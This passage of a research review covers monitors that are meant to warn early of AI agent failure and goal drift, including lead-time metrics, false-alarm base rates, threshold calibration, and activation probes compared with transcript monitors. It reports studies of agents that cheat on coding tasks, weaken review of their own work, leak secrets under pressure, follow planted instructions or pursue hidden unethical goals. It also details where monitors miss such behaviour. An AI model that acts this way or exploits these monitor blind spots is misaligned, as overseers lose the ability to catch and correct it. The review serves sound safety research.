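Most recorded agent runs are labeled with their final outcome but not with the step where the agent first went wrong. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures lead from the end of the run. Its monitor reads the text of a run and is trained only on whether past runs succeeded or failed. Lead is the fraction of the run that remains at the first alarm, averaged over all failed runs, with missed failures counted as zero. In one example, a support agent tries to restore picture messaging on a customer's phone but never corrects the phone's network setting. The monitor raises an alarm at step 13 and the run fails at step 20, so the lead is 7/20, or 35%. That figure doesn't show whether the agent first went wrong at step 2 or step 12.

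This measure shows that some alarms come late. With a 10% false-alarm budget, a simple method that flags unusual patterns of tool use caught every failed run on three of the four benchmarks. But its average lead was only 4% to 8% of the run, or one to three steps in a run of 30.

Measuring lead time back from the end of a run can also affect what the monitor learns. Huang and colleagues trained a monitor to predict failure within the next three steps, labeling every earlier step of a failed run as negative even if the agent had already made the fatal mistake. These labels discourage the monitor from raising an alarm when the mistake occurs. When they instead trained it to predict failure at any later point, its lead on a customer-service benchmark rose from 17% to 55% of the run, while the share of failures it caught fell from nearly 100% to 88%.

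An agent can keep running long after the mistake that leads to its failure. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had people find the earliest uncorrected error that led to failure in each of 1,140 agent runs. The median run continued for 48 steps after that error, and 28% continued for more than 100. In a run with the median gap, an alarm 30 steps before the end would look early but would come 18 steps after the error.

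*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the time before the end of a run more finely. In 1,184 failed runs by coding agents, annotators marked three points: the decisive error, the step after which the agent did not recover, and the first visible sign of trouble. Half of the runs had reached the decisive error by step 7, the point of no recovery by about step 12, and a visible sign by about step 16. The table uses the steps from one of the paper's example runs, with an invented alarm at step 6 and an invented end at step 20.

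| Event | Step | Lead of an alarm at step 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | 4 | −2 |
| Point of no recovery | 7 | 1 |
| First visible sign | 14 | 8 |
| End of the run | 20 | 14 |

The alarm is a detection by the definitions used here, because the agent has already taken the wrong action. It could still be useful, since it comes just before the point of no recovery and long before anyone would notice the problem, but it is not evidence that the agent's internal state changed before its behavior did.

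Zhao and colleagues note that the point of no recovery is only the point after which they observed no recovery, so recovery may still have been possible. The restarts in *ProAS* showed that an agent can sometimes still succeed from late in a failed run.

### Alarms that follow the doctors

Hospitals have had the same problem with alarms for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Epic sepsis model, which many US hospitals use, estimates each inpatient's risk every 20 minutes. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested it on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, about 5% of which involved sepsis. They represented each stay by its highest risk estimate, much as De Negri and colleagues did with replies, but varied when they stopped counting estimates.

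| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Until the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% |

Orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate tests counted as signs that a doctor suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the formal criteria. Antibiotic orders are among the model's inputs, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. Before any such order, the model did no better than chance.

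Some of the fall occurs because less information is available early in a stay. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not orders. Its AUROC also fell between the last two cutoffs, from 0.60 to 0.51, but by less than the Epic model's.

The problem seems largely fixed in a later version of the Epic model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 at four health systems, measured against clinicians' first orders. For correctly flagged cases, the median alarm came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those orders, depending on the site.

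The effect of excluding late predictions also depends on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, excluding predictions made after orders for blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics slightly lowered the AUROC under one official definition but not under two others.

In an agent's run, the counterpart of the doctor's order is the point where the agent writes that something is wrong. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), annotators reviewed runs of computer-use agents and marked the step that caused a failure and the step where the agent first explicitly recognized it. A monitor that reads activations could score well by responding to that admission, which anyone can read in the transcript. Researchers could test for this by adapting the method of Kamran and colleagues and counting only alarms raised before the agent's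 first admission.

### Dating the start of drift

A repetition loop starts at a specific token, even if people sometimes misidentify it, but goal drift may have no exact starting point, as the trading example showed.

Even for ordinary failures, annotators often disagree about where a long run went wrong. Zhang and colleagues had two or more people independently label 294 runs. Pairs of annotators chose exactly the same step 40% of the time, came within five steps of each other 50% of the time, and were more than 20 steps apart 38% of the time.

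Zhao and colleagues report much better agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 to 0.94 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Their runs were shorter, averaging about 42 steps compared with 156. Both annotators also started from the same draft, written by Claude Opus 4.6, which may have drawn them toward the same answer. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) keeps only the runs in which at least two of three annotators chose the same step. This gives cleaner labels but excludes ambiguous runs, which are likely to include those with gradual drift.

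Another approach is to construct runs in which the onset of drift is known. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) pairs each drifting run with a healthy one that begins the same way. The onset is the first step at which the agent exceeds its role, pursues a different goal or relies on evidence it doesn't have. Steps that only prepare for the departure don't count. In one pair, the agent has to change a browser's safe-browsing setting. Its first four steps follow the healthy run, and the fifth adds an unrequested command. When a language model labeled the onsets independently, it chose the same step 63% of the time and came within one step 84% of the time.

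He and colleagues used these runs to test a monitor that reads only the text. It raised its first alarm before the onset of drift in 3 of 81 drifting runs, at the onset in 56, and after the onset or never in the other 22.

Such pairs are good for testing detection, but they can't show whether activations give an early warning. If the two runs are identical up to the onset, a model reading them has identical activations up to that point, so any alarm before the onset would also go off in the healthy run. Testing for a precursor requires runs in which the agent drifted on its own.

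*ContextEcho* looked for the onset of drift by asking the model a fixed set of questions at chosen points in a long coding session and comparing the answers with those from a control session. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already drifted at the first step. Sonnet 4.6 showed no drift at step 5 and clear drift by step 25, while Opus 4.1 showed none within 1,500 steps. Each measurement averages 25 answers, so the method dates the drift for a model in a given session and would not suit a single run. It also can only place the onset between two measurements, which are 20 steps apart for Sonnet 4.6.

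A range like that may be the most accurate label for gradual drift. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends one for medical alarms, with lower and upper bounds on when the patient's decline became recognizable. An alarm before the lower bound counts as a warning, one after the upper bound counts as a detection, and one in between is unresolved.

To apply this to the trading agent, a team would write down what counts as drift, such as putting more than 20% of the budget into stocks that violate the goal. At least two people would then read each run without seeing the monitor's output or a model's draft. They would mark the earliest quarter in which the drift might have begun and the quarter by which it clearly had. If the readers disagreed, the team would widen the range and keep the run in the data.

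In the invented run from the first section, the range would be quarters 7 to 8. The alarm in quarter 6 is a warning with a lead of one to two quarters, but an alarm in quarter 7 would be unresolved. The disagreements in *LongRCA Bench* suggest that ranges in real runs would sometimes be 20 steps wide, in which case an alarm would have to come very early to count as a warning.

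## How many false alarms does an early warning cost?

The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on how rare drift is. Suppose an operator runs an agent 10,000 times and it drifts in 1% of the runs. A monitor flags 72% of the drifting runs and falsely flags 5% of the healthy ones. It then raises 72 correct alarms from the 100 drifting runs and 495 false alarms from the 9,900 healthy runs, so only about one alarm in eight is correct.

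Few activation monitors do even that well. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors in four settings with thresholds fixed in advance. When allowed a 5% false-alarm rate, the best monitors caught 64% of cases in one setting and 72% in another. They caught almost nothing in a third, and the fourth had too little data to set a threshold.

### When drift is rare

Precision is the share of alarms that are right. If a share π of runs drift, and the monitor has detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, then:

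precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The table applies this to the monitor in the example.

| Share of runs that drift | Correct alarms per 10,000 runs | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,600 | 250 | 94% |
| 10% | 720 | 450 | 62% |
| 2% | 144 | 490 | 23% |
| 1% | 72 | 495 | 13% |
| 0.1% | 7 | 500 | 1% |

The monitor and its AUROC are the same in every row. For half of its alarms to be correct when 1% of runs drift, an operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.7% without detecting fewer of the drifting runs.

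Serious misbehavior in ordinary use seems about this rare. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used a language model to judge 8,600 real coding sessions. In the public part of the data, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening the review of its work without permission. By contrast, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases in the eleven evaluations reviewed in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026).

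The same problem arises in computer security, where Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that detecting intruders requires a low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. Erbacher (2022) recounts this argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and adds that people in the field still lacked a clear idea of how low the false-alarm rate has to be.

Some recent work on agents does report precision, though at fairly high base rates. *StepShield* (2026) describes a language-model judge that catches 95.4% of rogue runs with a 5.6% false-alarm rate. When 8.1% of runs are rogue, 60% of its alarms are correct. If only 1% were rogue, about 15% would be correct. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict unethical actions before they happen, assumes a base rate of 8%. It counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most a quarter of the cases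 and at least 70% of its alarms are correct. A monitor that barely met both requirements would have a false-alarm rate of about 3%, and at a base rate of 1%, about a fifth of its alarms would be correct.

Precision also depends on the kind of healthy runs being monitored. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors reads an agent's tool calls to detect whether planted instructions have hijacked it. Its AUROC was 0.879, but with 2% of runs hijacked, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every correct one. It flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs and 39% of the benchmark's hard harmless runs. At the same hijacking rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard. For a drift monitor, the hard cases would include agents that struggle with a task without cheating, like the Qwen runs on impossible coding tasks in which task badness rose as high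 as it does before a cheat.

### Alarms add up over a run

In the example, 5% is the false-alarm rate for a whole run. Many researchers set their thresholds for a single step instead. If each step of a healthy run has a probability p of a false alarm, independently of the others, the probability of at least one in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each step independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 23% over five steps, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. Keeping that chance at 5% over twenty steps would require a per-step rate of about 0.26%.

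Steps in the same run usually aren't independent, because a run that looks suspicious at one step tends to look suspicious at the next. Without assuming independence, we can conclude only that the false alarm rate per run is between p and np, and at most 100%. It equals p if the same runs set off the monitor at every step, and np if no run sets it off more than once. With p = 5% and ten steps, the range is 5% to 50%. The rate per step therefore only loosely constrains the rate per run, and collecting more steps from the same runs doesn't solve this problem.

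Raghav (2026) measured both rates in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*. In these experiments, one agent holds a secret, such as a software access token, that its operator has told it never to share. Another agent requests it for up to 20 rounds, and the first often refuses several times before giving in. A linear probe reads Qwen3-32B's activations before each model call and predicts whether that call will leak the secret. Raghav set the threshold so that the probe flagged 5% of calls in control runs, where nobody asked for the secret.

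On new runs, the probe flagged 31 of 38 leaking calls (82%), and 24% of the calls it flagged were real leaks. Runs in which the agent never leaked had a median of 23 calls, and 59% of them had at least one false alarm. If false alarms had been independent, about 69% would have, so clustering reduced the share of runs with a false alarm only a little.

How much false alarms matter depends on what an alarm does. If it sends a single call to a reviewer, the reviewer sees about one call in twenty. If it stops the agent, the operator loses most of the healthy runs. Raghav also tried a stricter threshold that flagged only about one in twenty of the runs without a leak, and it caught 26% of the runs with one. That figure may be slightly optimistic because Raghav chose the threshold using the test runs, to illustrate the trade-off.

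To reduce false alarms, Raghav required a text monitor to agree with the probe before stopping a run, again allowing about one healthy run in twenty to be stopped. The best pairing caught 9 of the 38 leaks, compared with 10 for the probe alone. The text monitor missed most leaks at such a strict setting, so requiring agreement also discarded correct alarms. Raghav suggests passing alarms to a reviewer with different information, such as a person or a check on the drafted reply.

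Operators can keep false alarms from accumulating over a run by recording the highest score in each healthy run and choosing a threshold that few of those maximums exceed. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) compared several rules for stopping an agent's run, including one that took a language model's estimates at face value. The model estimated the agent's probability of success after each step of a question-answering run, and the rule stopped the run if the estimate ever fell below 40%. The rule was meant to stop at most 40% of successful runs, but on one set of questions it stopped 60%.

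Another common remedy is to require several flags in a row before raising an alarm. For repetition loops, De Negri and colleagues required 16 or 64 consecutive flagged tokens. Isolated flags no longer raised an alarm, so they could lower the threshold within the same 5% limit on false alarms, and the probes flagged more of the text before a loop. But the first alarm came no earlier, because many of the extra flags appeared before the required number had accumulated.

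### The price of an earlier alarm

Raghav's probe gives some idea of how quickly false alarms increase as warnings come earlier. On scenarios left out of its training, its AUROC was 0.96 for predicting whether the current call would leak, 0.75 for the next call, and 0.53 for whether the run would ever leak.

If the scores of leaking and other calls followed bell curves of equal width, a false-alarm rate of 5% per call would catch about 80% of leaks at the leaking call, close to the 82% that Raghav observed. The same false-alarm rate would catch about 24% one call earlier. In this experiment, catching 80% one call earlier would mean flagging about 46% of the other calls, roughly nine times as many false alarms.

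Even when a monitor already gives some warning, getting more early warnings can also add many false alarms. With De Negri and colleagues' Apertus probe, doubling the allowed false-alarm rate from 5% to 10% raised the early-warning rate from 66% to 75%. Apertus falls into a loop in about 3% of its replies, so in 10,000 replies the higher allowance would give about 27 more early warnings and about 485 more false alarms, or 18 false alarms for each additional warning.

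### Four settings, with thresholds fixed in advance

Gao's audit tests whether activation monitors remain useful once an operator has to commit to a threshold. Its four settings differ in what the monitor predicts, when it reads the activations, and what counts as one unit, meaning a single case where an operator would have to deal with a false alarm.

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | When it reads | One unit |
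|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether an input is high-stakes | On reading the input | One input |
| LASR | Whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request | Before the reply | One request |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will carry out planted instructions | Just after a tool result delivers them | One security case, attempted ten times |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a browser agent will fail its task | Before each browser action | One type of request |

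In each setting, Gao compared an activation monitor, a transcript-only monitor and a joint monitor that combines the two. The transcript-only monitor for Models Under Pressure uses only the words of the input. In the other settings it is stronger and also uses predictions from Qwen-14B, a larger model that reads the same text.

Gao trained the monitors on one set of units, chose the thresholds on a second and tested on a third without further changes. If a unit contained several healthy attempts, Gao used the highest score among them. The plan also required a monitor to catch at least 80% of cases at both a 5% and a 10% false-alarm limit. This requirement is a judgment about usefulness, and another operator might choose a different one.

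In the results below, each budget column gives the share of cases caught, followed by the false-alarm rate on the test set.

| Setting | Monitor | AUROC | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Transcript-only | 0.940 | 38%, 0.3% | 67%, 5.0% |
| | Activation | 0.945 | 50%, 1.0% | 65%, 2.0% |
| | Joint | 0.957 | 64%, 0.7% | 74%, 2.3% |
| LASR | Transcript-only | 0.899 | 61%, 4.7% | 74%, 11.8% |
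| | Activation | 0.934 | 72%, 1.8% | 78%, 8.7% |
| | Joint | 0.935 | 72%, 2.4% | 78%, 9.1% |
| AgentDojo | Transcript-only | 0.786 | 5%, 2.7% | 58%, 20.0% |
| | Activation | 0.803 | 5%, 0% | 53%, 18.7% |
| | Joint | 0.799 | 3%, 0% | 58%, 20.0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Transcript-only | 0.850 | no threshold | no threshold |
| | Activation | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |
| | Joint | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

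No monitor reached 80% detection at either budget. The gap between AUROC and detection was widest for a secondary AgentDojo monitor, which averages activations over the whole prompt instead of using those at the last token. Its AUROC on single attempts was 0.92, but of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, it caught none at the 5% budget and four at the 10% budget.

A monitor can rank most cases correctly and still catch nothing if a few healthy cases with very high scores determine the threshold. Suppose five of 100 healthy cases score above every unsafe case and the other 95 score below every unsafe case. The AUROC is 0.95, but a threshold at the second-highest healthy score, where Gao's rule put it for AgentDojo at the 5% budget, misses every unsafe case.

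A high AUROC can therefore be the wrong goal when training a monitor. In a follow-up on LASR, Gao trained the monitor to rank well only at false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it caught 81% instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. The improvement is tentative because Gao had already seen the test results, and a similar attempt at a 5% limit made detection worse.

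### Why 59 healthy cases

Gao required 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate was within the budget. For a 5% budget, this takes at least 59 independent healthy units.

The most cautious threshold that still allows any alarms is the highest score among the healthy calibration units. It is too low if more than 5% of all healthy units would exceed it. That can happen only if every calibration unit came from the lower-scoring 95%, so that none of the top 5% was in the sample. With m independent units, the probability of this is 0.95ᵐ. It is 5.1% for 58 units and 4.9% for 59, so 59 is the smallest number that gives 95% confidence. In general, for a budget α and an accepted risk of error δ,

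m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

A 10% budget needs 29 units and a 1% budget needs 299.

The threshold can be lower when there are more healthy calibration cases. AgentDojo had 100, so the threshold could be set at the second-highest score for the 5% false-alarm budget and the fifth-highest for the 10% budget. LASR had 372, so the threshold could be set at the 12th-highest and 28th-highest scores, respectively.

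ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 scores for setting the threshold. If the threshold is the highest of them, there is a 31% chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 5%, and a 9% chance that it exceeds 10%. Gao's rule accepts at most a 5% chance, so it raised no alarms. Its false-alarm rate on the test set was therefore zero, which Gao reports as an abstention. Huang and colleagues tested a simplified form of their text monitor with a 10% false-alarm budget. In 25 of 48 versions, the threshold was higher than any score the monitor could give, so it also never raised an alarm.

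There were many readings but too few independent units. The ST-WebAgentBench test set alone contained 2,237 readings taken before browser actions, but many came from variants of the same request. Ten attempts at one task tend to produce similar scores, so counting them as ten independent units would make the threshold look much better supported than it is.

A weaker guarantee, which holds only on average over possible calibration sets, needs fewer healthy cases. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Gao's kind of guarantee. By the paper's formula for this weaker guarantee, a 5% budget needs 19 healthy cases, so the browser agent's 23 would have been enough. But the operator has only one calibration set, and there would still be a 31% chance that its threshold is too low.

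The stronger guarantee also reduces how many high-stakes inputs the monitor catches. For Models Under Pressure, Gao had 69 healthy inputs and had to set the 5% threshold at the highest score among them. On average, such a threshold flags only one healthy input in 70, or 1.4%. The joint monitor flagged 0.7%, far below the 5% allowed, and a lower threshold would have caught more of the high-stakes inputs.

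### Too little data, overlapping scores or different work

The browser agent's monitor failed because it had too few calibration cases. Its AUROC of 0.874 suggests that the agent's activations contained a useful signal, but testing whether that signal could support a reliable alarm would have required additional healthy runs.

The LASR monitors had plenty of healthy requests, but the scores of refused and accepted requests overlapped. More data would not have solved this problem at the 5% budget, because only a better signal can fix overlap. Even when Gao dropped the confidence requirement and set the activation threshold at the nominal 5% level, detection rose only from 72% to 75%. Overlap was much worse on AgentDojo, where the activation monitor caught two of 38 unsafe cases at the same budget.

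At the 10% budget on AgentDojo, the threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 healthy scores, which should flag about 5% of similar healthy cases. The activation monitor flagged 14 of 75 healthy test cases, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been less than 0.2%. The test cases involved different user tasks, and their scores evidently ran higher. The transcript-only monitor raised 15 false alarms, so the problem wasn't specific to activations.

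Monitors tend to stay closer to their false-alarm limits when the kind of work stays the same. Huang and colleagues randomly divided runs from four agent benchmarks into calibration and test sets and set a 10% false-alarm limit for several simple text monitors. Their rates on the test sets were 6–13%. Abbasi and colleagues tested their detector on a whole area of work left out of training, such as email or coding. Its false-alarm rate rose from 12–32%, depending on the area, to 50–72%. Resetting the threshold on 200 unlabeled runs from the new area brought the rate down only to 22–31%.

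Reusing the training runs for calibration causes a similar mismatch, because the probe may have memorized them. When Raghav set the whole-run threshold on training runs, the probe flagged 29% of new runs that had no leak, instead of about 5%.

An overall rate also doesn't show whether alarms are concentrated in one kind of work. AgentDojo covers four kinds, including tasks in a simulated Slack workspace. At the 5% budget, every correct alarm and both of the transcript-only monitor's false alarms came from Slack. The false-alarm rate there was 14%, compared with 2.7% overall, so an operator who used the agent mainly for Slack would have seen false alarms much more often than the overall rate suggests.

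### Where activations helped

Adding activations to the transcript-only monitor improved detection in two of the four settings. At the 5% budget, the share of high-stakes inputs caught rose by 26 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15 to 43). For refusals, the gain was 11 points (8 to 14). About a fifth of the refusal test requests also appeared in the training data, but the gain was still 8 points on the others.

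The gains were smaller at the 10% budget, at 8 points for high-stakes inputs and 4 for refusals, and the 8-point gain could be chance. The high-stakes gain was also measured against a weaker baseline, a transcript-only monitor that used only words. Activations alone did not clearly beat that monitor, so the improvement came from combining the two.

Adding activations did not help on AgentDojo. The joint monitor caught one case fewer than the transcript-only monitor at the 5% budget, and the same cases at the 10% budget. On ST-WebAgentBench, adding activations raised the AUROC by 0.02, which could be chance. The two settings with clear gains involve a single input or reply, and the other two involve agents that act over several steps. Four settings are too few to tell whether that pattern is general.

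### The ten-attempt unit and other limits

Gao's AgentDojo figures depend heavily on counting ten attempts at the same task as one case. A false alarm on any safe attempt counts against the monitor, and an alarm on any unsafe attempt counts in its favor. Of the 82 test cases, 31 contained both safe and unsafe attempts, so they entered both calculations. The figures apply to a system that may retry a task up to ten times, not to one that runs each task once or stops at the first alarm.

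When Gao recalculated the results using only the first attempt, the transcript-only monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% budget with no false alarms, compared with 2 of 38 for ten attempts. But only four of the ten single attempts had enough healthy calibration cases for a 5% threshold, and the share of unsafe cases caught varied from 5% to 36% among those four.

The evidence has other limits. AgentDojo had 38 unsafe cases, below Gao's preset minimum of 40. Both agent tests used one layer of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and AgentDojo covered a single type of attack. Gao designed the analysis of Models Under Pressure and LASR after seeing earlier results for both. The four settings aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often activation monitors fail in general. Gao also did not measure the cost of a review or an unnecessary stop.

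None of the four settings involves an agent that gradually drifts from its goal without an attacker. The high-stakes monitor doesn't predict behavior, and the AgentDojo monitor starts only after the planted instructions have arrived. To weigh a drift warning's false alarms against its benefit, a team would need at least 59 independent healthy runs of the agent's actual work to set a 5% threshold, plus enough runs that drifted on their own to measure how many the warning catches and how early.

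## Does the internal reading reveal anything that the transcript does not?

In principle, a perfect reader of the transcript would learn nothing more from the activations, because the model computes them from the text it has read and written. Real monitors are far from perfect, and a probe can pick up a signal that they miss. But some text monitors also warn before a failure, so an internal signal that precedes the failure may still come later than the evidence in the transcript.

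### The perfect reader

Gao states the argument formally. Let O be all the text available to the model so far, A the activation it computes from that text, and Y what happens next, such as whether the agent cheats within five steps. If the model is fixed and its calculation involves no chance, then A = f(O) for some function f, and

I(Y; A | O) = 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the activation would reduce uncertainty about Y for someone who already knew the text. It is zero because the text determines the activation. Any alarm rule h(A) is also a rule about the text, h(f(O)), so the best text rule makes no more errors than the best activation rule.

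The perfect reader can use any calculation, including running a copy of the model on the transcript and applying the probe to the copy's activations. The equation therefore doesn't imply that a person or a different language model could find the signal by reading the transcript.

It also fails if the monitor's transcript is incomplete. Suppose half of an operator's agents have a system prompt that tells them to favor one supplier, and the logs leave out system prompts. Before an agent orders anything, someone with the logs can only guess whether it has that prompt, while a probe might be right every time. The same can happen when a company shows only a summary of the model's reasoning. In these cases, the information the activations add is about text that somebody withheld. Gao therefore asks researchers to state any such omission.

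Direct changes to a model can also alter its internal state without changing the transcript. When Beckmann and Butlin edited the stored results of a conversation, the model described itself differently although the conversation's text was the same, so no one could have detected the edit by reading it.

Random sampling is different, because it limits both kinds of monitor. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and software usually draws one at random. If the choice between an honest fix and a cheat comes down to one draw, with a 30% chance of the cheat, then before the draw neither the text nor the activations reveal the outcome. The best possible forecast is 30% either way. After the draw, the chosen token is part of the text. A long run contains thousands of such draws, which limits how far ahead any monitor can see. (Rounding can also make activations differ slightly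 between two computations on the same text, so on real hardware the equation is only approximately true.)

### What real monitors miss

A transcript may determine what an agent is likely to do even if no text monitor that is practical to run can work it out, just as the digits of a large number determine its prime factors but someone who knows the digits may be unable to find them. The agent's model has already done part of the calculation, and a probe can read the result with little extra computation. Gao found that recording one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model added no measurable delay for a single request and 0.067% for eight simultaneous requests. A text monitor that relies on a second language model has to run that model as well.

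Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, found that a linear probe on a model's activations predicted whether its final response would be safe significantly better than people, capable language models and text classifiers did from the written reasoning. The probe did well even on early parts of the reasoning. Chan and colleagues explain that the written reasoning often misrepresents what the model will do. De Negri and colleagues found a similar pattern with repetition loops. On two of three models, their probes usually detected a loop before it began, while simple text rules usually detected it afterward. Those rules were fixed formulas, however, which are a weaker comparison than a capable reader of the text.

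The size of the internal reading's advantage over the transcript can depend on how developers train the model. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method meant to make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. On three safety benchmarks, the method improved predictions of whether the response would be safe, both for monitors that read the reasoning and for a probe on the activations. A text monitor that fails on one version of a model may therefore do better on the next version.

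### Before the act, or before a reader could tell

Suppose an agent cheats at step 20, and a good text monitor with the same false-alarm rate as the probe would raise an alarm at step 14. If the probe fires at step 16, it gives four steps of warning, two fewer than the text monitor. If it fires at step 12, it gives eight steps of warning, two more than the text monitor. Both results count as early warnings by the definition used so far, but only in the second would the operator get an earlier warning from the probe than from the transcript.

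The information argument implies that an internal signal cannot reveal drift earlier than a perfect reader of the full text could, so any claim that the signal came first depends on which reader it is compared with. This matters for the Assistant Axis, where the user's latest message accounted for most of the variation in the projection. A fall in the projection might come before a harmful reply but after a user message that would have alerted anyone reading the conversation.

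### Counting up risk

Text monitors sometimes give several steps of warning. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) built one for data leaks, where each step can look acceptable by itself. For example, an agent asked to share customer feedback might search a database, read customers' emails, save a working file and then send the raw data to an outside address.

Their monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules turn these into one of five risk levels, from safe to violated. The team used 285 runs to estimate the probability of moving from each level to each other level in one step, then combined these probabilities to calculate the chance of a violation within several steps. For example, an agent at the mild level has a 13% chance of a violation on the next step. It also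 has a 74% chance of staying at mild, followed by a 13% chance of a violation on the step after, and a small chance of reaching a violation through a higher level. Its total chance of a violation is about 24% within two steps and 46% within five.

The team ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks and tested the monitor on 72 held-out runs. It caught 36 of the 38 runs with a violation, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and falsely flagged 4 of the other 34. A language model that judged each step in isolation caught 53% of the violations and flagged 38% of the safe runs. However, it was instructed to decide whether the current step was a violation, not whether one was coming.

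Much of the monitor's success may come from the type of task. The monitor uses separate probabilities for each of four task types. Violations occurred in all 100 communication runs, 80 of 100 data-handling runs, and 6 of 157 technical runs. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task before it started would have caught 97% of the violations across all 357 runs, with a false-alarm rate of 12%. This rule performs about as well as the monitor and gives earlier warning, without using any data on the agent's behavior.

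The labels also favor the monitor, because the same rules about tools and data define both the risk levels and the violations. The rules don't account for whether the agent removed the private details before sending an email, so the 3.7-step lead is measured to a combination of tool calls that isn't always a leak.

### The shape of a conversation

*PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) tried to predict whether an attack on a chatbot would succeed, using the shape of the conversation instead of its content. An attacking model started with innocent questions and escalated toward a harmful request over up to eight turns. The researchers turned each message into a vector, using either word counts or a separate text-embedding model, and treated the sequence of vectors as a path. They measured features such as the path's total length, the distance between its ends and the timing of unusual jumps.

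On 7,525 attacks against four models, these features separated successful from failed attacks with an AUROC of 0.991. But the number of turns accounted for nearly all of that separation. An attack stopped as soon as it succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while every failed attack ran to the eighth turn. When the team kept only conversations with at least six turns and cut them all to six turns, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70.

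With only the first two turns, it was still 0.61. A monitor using those turns flagged 59% of the attacks that would succeed and about 38% of those that would fail. Llama Guard 4, a model that screens messages for harmful content, did no better than chance on the same turns, as expected, since attackers usually save the harmful request for later.

Every conversation in the test was an attack, so the results don't show how many ordinary chats such a monitor would flag. They are still a useful control for studies like Kulkarni's, which measured the path of a model's activations through a conversation. If the path of the messages predicts an attack equally well, the activations add nothing to the prediction. The two studies tested different things, so comparing their scores can't show whether this is the case.

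### Stopping just before the first unethical step

The strongest text-based forecasts come from *PreAct-Bench*, a set of 1,000 short runs in five fields, including law, politics and cybersecurity. GPT-5-mini wrote the runs in pairs, with an agent doing the same task in both but also having a hidden unethical goal in one. In one example, an agent that handles PhD admissions publishes the criteria, revises the weights and discusses which applicants fit which faculty members. Each step looks normal, but together they prepare the agent to choose favored candidates. A monitor is given the steps before the first openly unethical one and predicts whether such a step is coming.

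The table gives F1 scores, which reflect both false alarms and misses.

| Reader | F1 |
|---|---|
| People | 0.91 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.85 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning off | 0.80 |
| Linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning on | 0.59 |
| Three guard models | 0.18–0.26 |

Since half the runs are unethical, flagging every run would score 0.67. The guard models, which are trained to recognize harmful content, scored much lower because they missed most of the unethical runs. Reasoning made Qwen worse, often because Qwen judged each step separately or accepted anything that looked like official procedure. GPT-5-mini's score may be inflated because it also wrote the runs, and the human score excludes annotators who did very badly.

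GPT-5.4 flagged 69% of the unethical runs before the first unethical step and raised no false alarms. That is a substantial early warning from text alone, though it falls just short of the benchmark's requirement of catching at least three quarters. No other model met that requirement while keeping enough of its alarms correct. Real drift may be harder to predict, because GPT-5-mini wrote the early steps to serve the hidden goal, whereas an agent that gives in to pressure at step 30 may have had no such goal at step 5.

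The probe used Llama's activations as Llama processed runs that another model had written. Like TRACES, it is a transcript-only monitor that uses an observer's internal state, so the comparison is between two ways of reading the same text. The probe's lower score therefore doesn't mean that activations are less informative than text. The probe was also among the best monitors when given only the first 40% of the available steps. Researchers would need runs that the monitored model produced itself to learn whether an acting agent's own state gives an earlier warning.

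### Known doses of harmful training

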